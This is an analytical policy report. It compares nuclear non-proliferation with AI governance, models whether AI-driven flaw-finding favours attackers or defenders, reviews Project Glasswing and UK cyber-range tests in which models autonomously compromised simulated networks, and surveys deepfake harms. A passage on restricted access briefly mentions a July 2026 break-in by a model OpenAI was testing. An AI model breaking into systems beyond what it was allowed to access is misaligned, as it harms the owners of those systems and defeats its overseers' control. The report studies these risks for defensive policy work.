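In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. Sweden, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and Libya all ended efforts that could have led to a bomb, though some had got much further than others. The treaty was only part of the reason, since American alliances and pressure also held some states back. Most states capable of building a bomb have none, which is a far better outcome than Kennedy feared.

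Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material. The accounts for that material could balance because much of the weapons work was happening elsewhere. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places a state has not declared as nuclear sites.

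In North Korea, IAEA inspectors detected the cheating in time, but other states failed to stop it. In 1992, the inspectors' samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Years of negotiation followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran is the current test. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, a news agency report from June 2026, cites the IAEA's estimate that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the American strikes of June 2025. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A now-defunct 2015 agreement had limited enrichment to 3.67%. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed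 sites since the strikes. Iran has also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without access, the IAEA cannot say where the uranium is.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, called the IAEA's safeguards record "extraordinarily successful" except in Iraq. They also credited the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere but North Korea, including in Iran "thus far". Events since 2025 make the claim about Iran hard to sustain, although inspections there stopped partly because of the attacks on the country.

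The level of assurance also varies among states that cooperate. The EU told the IAEA's board that the agency had reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that it believed all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the same full set of checks. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA could vouch only for the material and facilities under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT.

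NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. On 22 May 2026 the latest conference became the third in a row to end without agreement. Its president called a third failure "disastrous". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason for the failure was a line in the draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. In 2022 Russia had objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and in 2015 the United States had blocked agreement over a plan for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

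A failed conference doesn't cancel the treaty or end inspections, but the wider arms control system has weakened. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Safeguards give other countries evidence, but their response depends on whether the major powers can still agree.

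### Why states let the inspectors in

Surprisingly many states accepted such intrusive inspections. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from peaceful use. If the two look alike, satellites and spies are not enough, and inspectors have to go inside facilities. Integration is how widely a country uses the technology across its armed forces and economy. Inspecting a widely used technology can reveal many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

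Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, from firearms to drones. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 cases.

| | Niche | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. Two cases: long-range rockets after 1970 and early space technology | Agreements possible with limited or no inspection. Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
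| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection. Six cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements almost always failed. Five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970 |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish because an enrichment plant for reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. In 1967 an American official argued that governments could often find nuclear facilities by their own means but usually could not tell what went on inside them without an inspection. Nuclear technology is also niche, so inspectors at a power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal commercial secrets, but the secrets at risk were about nuclear technology. The officials also saw a benefit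 in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Warships are the opposite case. Shipyards are full of military and commercial secrets, but a battleship's guns and armour are hard to disguise. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore did not provide for inspections, and governments relied on their own intelligence to check one another's fleets.

Rockets show that a technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States wanted extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in underground silos, while civilian rockets had become larger and still used well-known launch sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed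 on limits.

By contrast, military and civilian uses of space technology became harder to separate. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American space shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. American officials thought they would need inspections to verify a ban but feared what inspectors would learn.

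Politics could also explain that failure, since relations between the superpowers worsened sharply at the end of 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled before then, and that the two countries signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979. This makes their explanation more convincing, but they examine only five widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and no one can rerun the negotiations with a different technology. Only one of the five, modern biotechnology, led to an agreement. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system and did not stop Biopreparat.

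### Where AI might fall

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among their 24 technologies. They expect AI to be widely used and its military and civilian uses to be hard to distinguish, which would place it among the technologies for which agreements have almost always failed. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket may have much in common with one that plans supplies for an army, and an inspector might need to see a model's inner workings to tell which it is. That inspection could also expose a company's trade secrets and other military systems. Their appendix puts semiconductors and high-performance computers in the same category, but the main count excludes them because they are not weapons.

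That seems right for general-purpose models today, but less certain for AI as a whole. A model trained only to design viruses would have far fewer uses than a chatbot, so it might be closer to nuclear technology, and inspecting it might reveal little else. A model that finds software flaws looks much more like cyber weapons. Hickey (2024), which Hatz reviews, argues that designers could make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. No one has yet shown how to do this reliably for software that users can alter.

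The classification also applies only to agreements between states about weapons. A government can send inspectors into its own companies without showing anything to a rival power, and police don't need a treaty to investigate fraud committed with AI. Poor prospects for an international agreement on military AI therefore don't rule out domestic licensing or incident reporting.

For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of limiting who has a capability. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) makes a similar proposal, citing a 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to use hacking to steal intellectual property. The pledge did not require either country to give up the ability to hack. The drawback of this approach is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. States might accept that risk for an influence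 campaign, but not for a biological weapon that could start a pandemic.

### The dispute over the analogy

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating a dangerous technology. Researchers had begun to draw on nuclear history years earlier, and Hatz sorts their work into four areas: how societies first respond to a transformative technology, competition between rival powers, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Many of the works on an "IAEA for AI" stress that the model has limits, because the agency has had trouble with enforcement and because software that changes quickly and spreads easily is hard to monitor.

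Critics mainly object that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Afina and Lewis observe that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, and that tiny traces of these materials can reveal a secret programme. AI is mostly software. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, since one Taiwanese company dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China, competitors may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

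AI Frontiers also points out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no single threshold that an agreement could forbid states to cross. This is a strong argument against treating AI in general like nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for particular capabilities, because the ability to help a novice past the last obstacle to a biological weapon might be such a threshold.

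Afina and Lewis added in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential or catastrophic risk. They preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits and a gradual release of new products. Their claim about the evidence now looks weaker than their point about materials, because doubts about whether AI could help people make biological weapons led several developers to add safeguards in 2025. A drug regulator also issues licenses, so their proposal has much in common with the NRC, even though they reject the IAEA as a model.

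Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to how nuclear comparisons steer policy. In 2024, for example, a US congressional commission recommended racing for advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Gibbons does find one comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But the harm from a release comes later, through the people who use the model, so it is harder to trace back to that decision.

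Some critics go further and say that nuclear technology has a clear boundary that AI lacks. Klyman and Piliero write of "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear use, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. They argue that the same AI system, by contrast, might design medicines or neurotoxins. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disagrees that the nuclear boundary is clear. She argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about where the line lay, and that states settled on the controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones.

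Röhrlich's argument is more convincing. Reprocessing has a peaceful purpose, although Klyman and Piliero say it has none. The IAEA's glossary describes reactor fuel made from mixed uranium and plutonium, and some countries have reprocessed used fuel commercially for decades. Negotiators also chose the 3.67% limit in the Iran agreement, rather than deriving it from physics. So the lack of a natural boundary in AI is not a reason to give up on drawing one. But the nuclear negotiators could express their compromise as a percentage or a weight that inspectors could measure, and nobody has found a measure of dangerous AI capability that works as well.

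Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, and examples of failed approaches to avoid. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same response. The plan also shows that governments can seriously consider ideas that would normally seem extreme, which Hatz describes as widening the range of policies people are willing to discuss. The same effect could make a Manhattan Project for AI seem reasonable, which is the sort of thing that worries Gibbons.

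Most criticism of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology concerns the spread of weapons. The comparison with plant safety requires much less similarity between the two, because a national regulator does not need a rival power's consent and can deal with one identifiable company at a time. Such regulation would still not cover anyone who downloads an open-weight model, so the table below treats frontier developers and open-weight models separately where the answer differs.

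| What made nuclear power governable | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Weapons need scarce materials | Partly. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, but anyone can copy a finished open-weight model |
| Inspectors can measure those materials in kilograms | No. Computing power is measurable but is only a rough guide to what a model can do |
| Secret work tends to leave physical traces | Partly. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a copied model is easy to hide |
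| Turning civilian material into a weapon takes time | Often not. A user can turn a model from helpful to harmful work with a new request |
| The technology is niche, so inspections expose little else | No for general-purpose models, perhaps for some specialised ones |
| A regulator can license and insure a known operator | Yes for frontier developers, no for most users of open-weight models |
| Engineers have long records of failures | Not yet, and models change before long records can build up |
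| Most states agree on the danger | Only partly. They agree more about some misuse than about AI as a whole |

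## Measuring whether attackers or defenders gain from finding software flaws

Skill at finding software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, because the people who maintain a program can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Enriched uranium, by contrast, does nothing to protect a city from a bomb. During 2026, AI models became good enough at finding flaws to change what both sides can do. Which side gains depends at least as much on how fast maintainers repair the flaws they find as on who searches better.

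### What the offence–defence balance measures

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, at given levels of effort. Scholars of war first used the idea to study how hard it is to seize territory. A common measure is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

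Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio may change when both sides spend more. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half its border. The attacker can go around it, so the wall achieves very little. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the attacker has a much harder job, even though their relative spending hasn't changed. France's Maginot Line left such a gap along the border with Belgium, partly because of cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan exploited it.

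Garfinkel and Dafoe write the attacker's expected success as a function, *F(A, D)*, where *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* is the defender's. To find out who gains as a technology improves, one holds the ratio of *A* to *D* fixed, raises both, and checks whether *F* goes up or down. The function depends on the kind of attack, the objective and the pair of opponents, so AI could help the defenders of a well-funded web browser and the attackers of an old hospital system at the same time.

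Their model of software concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. A program has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The number of zero days the attacker can expect to hold is:

*min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share the defender has missed. With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker expects 1 × 9/10, or 0.9 zero days. The figure rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 0.9 with nine and to zero with ten.

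As both sides invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. When both have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so the attacker can still exploit nearly all the flaws it has found. Once the defender has found almost all of them, the attacker can find few that the defender has missed.

The result holds only if the defender can eventually cover every opening and covering an opening closes it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition, because some interceptors may miss however many a ship fires, and too many in the air would get in one another's way. They expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker in the case of missiles.

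### An illustration with ten flaws

An attacker often needs only one way in, so the chance of having at least one usable flaw can matter more than the average number of flaws. The following example is simplified, and its numbers do not describe any real program.

A program has 10 flaws, and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*. For any one flaw, the probability that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*). The probability that the attacker holds at least one such flaw is therefore:

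*1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10*

This is about 61% when *p* is 0.1 and 94% when *p* is 0.5. It then falls to 39% at 0.95 and 9% at 0.99.

A better tool helps the defender only if it finds nearly all the flaws. If both sides have the same tool, the attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw is 61% whether the tool finds nine flaws in ten (*p* = 0.9) or one in ten (*p* = 0.1). The attacker's chance also rises with the number of flaws. In a program with 1,000 flaws, an attacker would almost certainly hold a usable one even at *p* = 0.99, because the defender would miss about ten.

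Assuming that the two sides search independently probably makes this too pessimistic. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they may find many of the same flaws, which the defender can then fix. If they found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would never hold one that the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe raised this possibility in 2019 and concluded that the short-run effect of automated searching was ambiguous.

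The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so fixing those flaws achieves little. A 2017 RAND study of zero days supported the claim, though not conclusively. Both drew on a period when people did most of the searching. If most searchers come to rely on a few AI models, Rescorla's argument should weaken, because attackers and defenders would be more likely to find the same flaws.

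The illustration also leaves out new flaws, which programmers add whenever they change the code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

### When repairs lag behind discovery

A flaw remains dangerous after a defender finds it. Somebody has to confirm the report, write a patch, test it and release it, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install the patch. Until an organisation does so, an attacker can still use the flaw against it.

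To account for this delay, let *f* be the share of discovered flaws that the defender has fixed by the time the attacker strikes. The attacker can then use any given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *fp*). The table shows the resulting chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw out of ten.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defender fixes all it finds in time | Fixes 90% in time | Fixes 50% in time |
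|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 95% | 39% | 77% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | Over 99% |

Even a defender who fixes nine in ten of the discovered flaws loses most of the benefit of excellent tools. If the defender fixes half or fewer, the attacker's chance of success never falls, however good the tools become. The later phase that favours defence therefore depends on fixing flaws as well as finding them.

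Careful organisations also have reasons to delay installing a patch, since it can break the system it is meant to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise new attacks, not to repair a flaw, but a bad patch can do the same kind of damage. An administrator might want to test a patch for a week before installing it.

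Some organisations cannot keep up with patches, however slowly they arrive. A small firm may have one technician, and a factory may depend on a machine whose manufacturer has closed. Publishing a patch can put them at greater risk for a while, because it helps attackers locate the flaw. Faster discovery can therefore make poorly staffed organisations less safe even as it makes well-staffed ones safer.

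### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began the largest attempt so far to let defenders search for software flaws before attackers do. It announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that the software industry would have time to prepare. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explains that the model was general-purpose and that its skill at security research worried the company. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

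By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the speed at which people could verify, disclose and patch flaws now limited progress, rather than the speed of finding them. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws by October.

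Repairs have come far more slowly than discoveries. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's ledger in November for *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of 37,966 reported findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Later figures look better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, or about 12%.

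These totals seem to cover different things. Glasswing's partners also search their own private code, and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. The shares are also not direct estimates of *f* in the illustration, since some of these flaws may be useless to an attacker. Still, 12% is very low, and the backlog was growing.

VulnCheck also questions how much the findings are worth. It could attribute 442 entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used. Anthropic had marked about 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real.

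The low number of known attacks is hard to interpret. It might mean that the flaws weren't very dangerous, or that defenders reached them before attackers did. The curl rejections are more clearly a problem, because each mistaken report takes time from the people who write the patches.

Organisations with enough staff have done much better. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave the Linux figure in a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). So AI-assisted discovery can lead to many repairs, but mostly where somebody pays for the engineers.

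From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait 30 days before publishing high- and critical-severity flaws. A short wait pressures maintainers to act and warns users sooner. But a volunteer maintainer with a backlog of unread reports may not manage a patch in 30 days, and publication would then help attackers more than users.

### What a model can do on its own

Finding a flaw is only one part of breaking into a company. An intruder usually has to combine several weaknesses and recover when a step fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can do this without human help.

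One of these ranges, called The Last Ones, simulates a small and weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second.

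The Decoder reports the institute's view that these skills are a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer trying only to build a better programming assistant will also tend to produce a model that is better at breaking into computer systems.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers had deliberately left a route for the model to find in The Last Ones, but they did not do so in Zero Energy. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC reviewed its design. In December, the AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the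 range.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

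Several test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no security staff watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access than intended. They had no login details but started roughly where an attacker with a first foothold would. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer openings to try but less to search through. The models had no internet access.

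In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the institute greatly increased the attacker's investment and held the defender's fixed. Its results are strong evidence that a skilled attack on a hardened network has become cheap, but they can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining more. To measure that, the institute would have to give the company's defenders the same model and let them search the network before the attack and monitor it during the attack. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than the range required.

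OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. A model qualifies for that rating if it can develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels against many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The institute said its results support the rating. Zero Energy is most relevant to the second condition.

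### Attacks outside the laboratory

For much of the year, it was unclear whether these abilities had led to more real attacks. In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that attackers would benefit more because defenders could not yet use AI as freely. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

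Chismon's warning is plausible because mistakes by AI agents can hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server and has to start again. The same mistake could do serious harm at a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network, so the hospital will want people to approve the changes, which takes time.

By late November, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining software that security professionals had built for authorised testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

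This evidence fits the patching problem better than it fits a surge in zero days. When a flaw is already public, the attacker does not have to find it, so the target's safety depends on whether it has fixed the flaw. Organisations that used to escape attack despite patching late, because few criminals had time to check every possible target, may no longer do so. Ordinary measures such as prompt updates still work against these attacks, which is more encouraging than if attackers were relying on flaws that nobody else knew about. Horne expects the danger to grow as attackers use AI to find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale.

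### Giving vetted defenders a head start

Differential access means giving vetted defenders a capability earlier than other people, or with fewer restrictions. Glasswing began as an early-access programme. In October 2026 Anthropic merged it with another programme into three tiers of access for security work, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Thesis9 reports a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where approved security users can get a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer of their requests, while the company continues to monitor its use.

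In the ten-flaw illustration, suppose that defenders get a tool that finds 90% of flaws and fix everything they find, while attackers can still find only 10%. The attackers' chance of holding a usable flaw is then about 10%. If attackers later get the same tool and defenders do nothing more, that chance goes back up to 61%, or to over 99% if defenders have repaired only half of what they found. A head start therefore helps defenders only for a while, and they have to use that time for repairs and further searches.

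Anthropic's lead over other leading developers was very short, since GPT-5.5 showed a comparable jump in ability in the same month. Defenders kept their head start because OpenAI could monitor its own model and restrict what it would do. The more important deadline is the release of an equally capable open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which would put the deadline between August and November 2026, counting from April. The lag may be longer, because the open-weight models that the institute tested matched only closed models from before Mythos Preview. The institute warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers can match April's jump.

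Seven months after the launch, VulnCheck could identify only 217 findings marked as fixed. The head start was long enough to discover an enormous number of flaws and for well-staffed organisations to repair many of their own, but too short for much of the open-source software they also depend on. A longer delay before public release would help, but probably less than paying people to check reports and write patches. By the definition used in this report, flaw-finding looks inherently risky for now, since even careful maintainers cannot clear the backlog with the resources they have. That could change if AI becomes as useful for writing and testing patches as it is for finding flaws.

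Restricting access also hinders the defenders who are left out. When Hugging Face's analysts investigated the July 2026 break-in by a model that OpenAI was testing, the safeguards on hosted models reportedly obstructed their work, and they turned to an open-weight model instead. An analyst trying to understand malicious code may send a chatbot much the same text as the person who wrote the code, so a filter that checks only the text can't reliably tell them apart.

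An open-weight model also lets the victim keep sensitive records in-house, but if the model is months behind, the victim may be investigating with a weaker tool than the attacker used. This incident weakens the case for applying the same refusals to everyone, but a single incident can't show that safeguards do more harm than good, because nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

Vetting can reduce this problem, though it tends to favour organisations that a developer already knows. A large bank can prove who it is and what it wants the model for, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them, and a two-person security firm may never have heard of the scheme. Admitting more people would bring in more of these defenders, but an attacker could steal any new account or obtain one by lying. Security teams also need approval before an incident,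 because analysts trying to find out what an intruder has taken can't wait a week for an application to be processed.

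## Verifying identity and origin when fakes look real

Generative AI can produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake photographs, voice recordings or videos of real people doing things they never did. Cloning a voice may take only a few seconds of recorded speech, and imitating a face only a few photographs, so anyone with a public social media account has probably already posted enough material.

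Defenders can sometimes defeat a fake without recognising it, whereas they have to find a software flaw before they can fix it. A clerk who gets a strange payment order that appears to come from a manager can ring the manager to check, and then the quality of the imitation doesn't matter. Checks like this work well against some uses of fakes but do nothing about others.

### Four harms from one capability

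Impersonation fraud works only if the victim believes the fake long enough to act on it. In 2024, the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in reported losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. This figure is a guide to how much voice and video fakes could help criminals steal, but it doesn't measure losses from such fakes, because most of these frauds needed only a convincing email. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

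In the best-known case, from January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The employee stopped suspecting one after a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, who all looked and sounded right but were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. According to Hong Kong police, the criminals had made the fakes from public footage, and the fake executives mostly gave orders without holding a real conversation. Arup said that nobody had broken into its computer systems. The tools for making such fakes have improved since.

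Sexual images of real people do harm whether or not anyone believes them. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that the chatbot had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. That estimate covers much more than nudity, since it includes images of people in underwear or swimwear. UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that pictures of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year.

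Political deception targets a whole audience. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The US communications regulator fined the consultant behind it $6 million. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Better tools have since lowered the cost of realistic video, but they still seem right on their main point, that political lies spread more because people want to hear them than because the evidence looks good.

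The fourth harm, which requires no fake, is that dishonest people can dismiss a true recording because the public knows recordings can be faked. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". In 2023, Tesla's lawyers were defending the company over a fatal crash and would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were authentic, arguing that his fame made him a likely target for deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any celebrity disown what they had said in public.

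### What each control can prove

People have four main ways to deal with a possible fake. They can look for signs of fakery, a hidden mark left by an AI tool, or a signed record of where the file came from. They can also ignore the file's appearance and check any request that came with it some other way.

| Control | What a positive result proves | What it leaves open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
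| Detection by people or software | Nothing for certain, only that the file resembles known fakes | Who made the file, and why | New AI tools leave different traces, and most alarms are false where fakes are rare |
| Watermark | Probably that a particular company's AI tool made or altered the file | Whether anyone meant to deceive. A missing mark proves nothing | Editing can erase it, and many tools never add one |
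| Signed provenance record | That the holder of a certain key vouched for this exact file | Whether the scene was staged or the signer was honest | Websites strip the record, or someone misuses a key |
| Call-back or second approval | That a person reached by a trusted route confirms the request | Whether that person is honest and well informed | The number on file is wrong, or staff skip the check |

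### Detection by people and software

People are poor at spotting fakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of about 56%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. In a later online quiz by Microsoft researchers, about 12,500 people judged whether images were real, and 62% of their 287,000 judgements were correct. For voices, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice and its original for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

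All of these tests used AI tools from 2025 or earlier, so people probably do worse against current ones. The researchers had also told participants to look for fakes, whereas someone who answers a call that sounds like a distressed relative has no such warning and much less time to think.

Software detects fakes better in the laboratory than outside it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Nuria Alejandra Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, using a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file. The best freely available detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as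 the researchers expected of human forensic experts. A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones. Compressing a video to send it over a messaging app can also destroy the traces.

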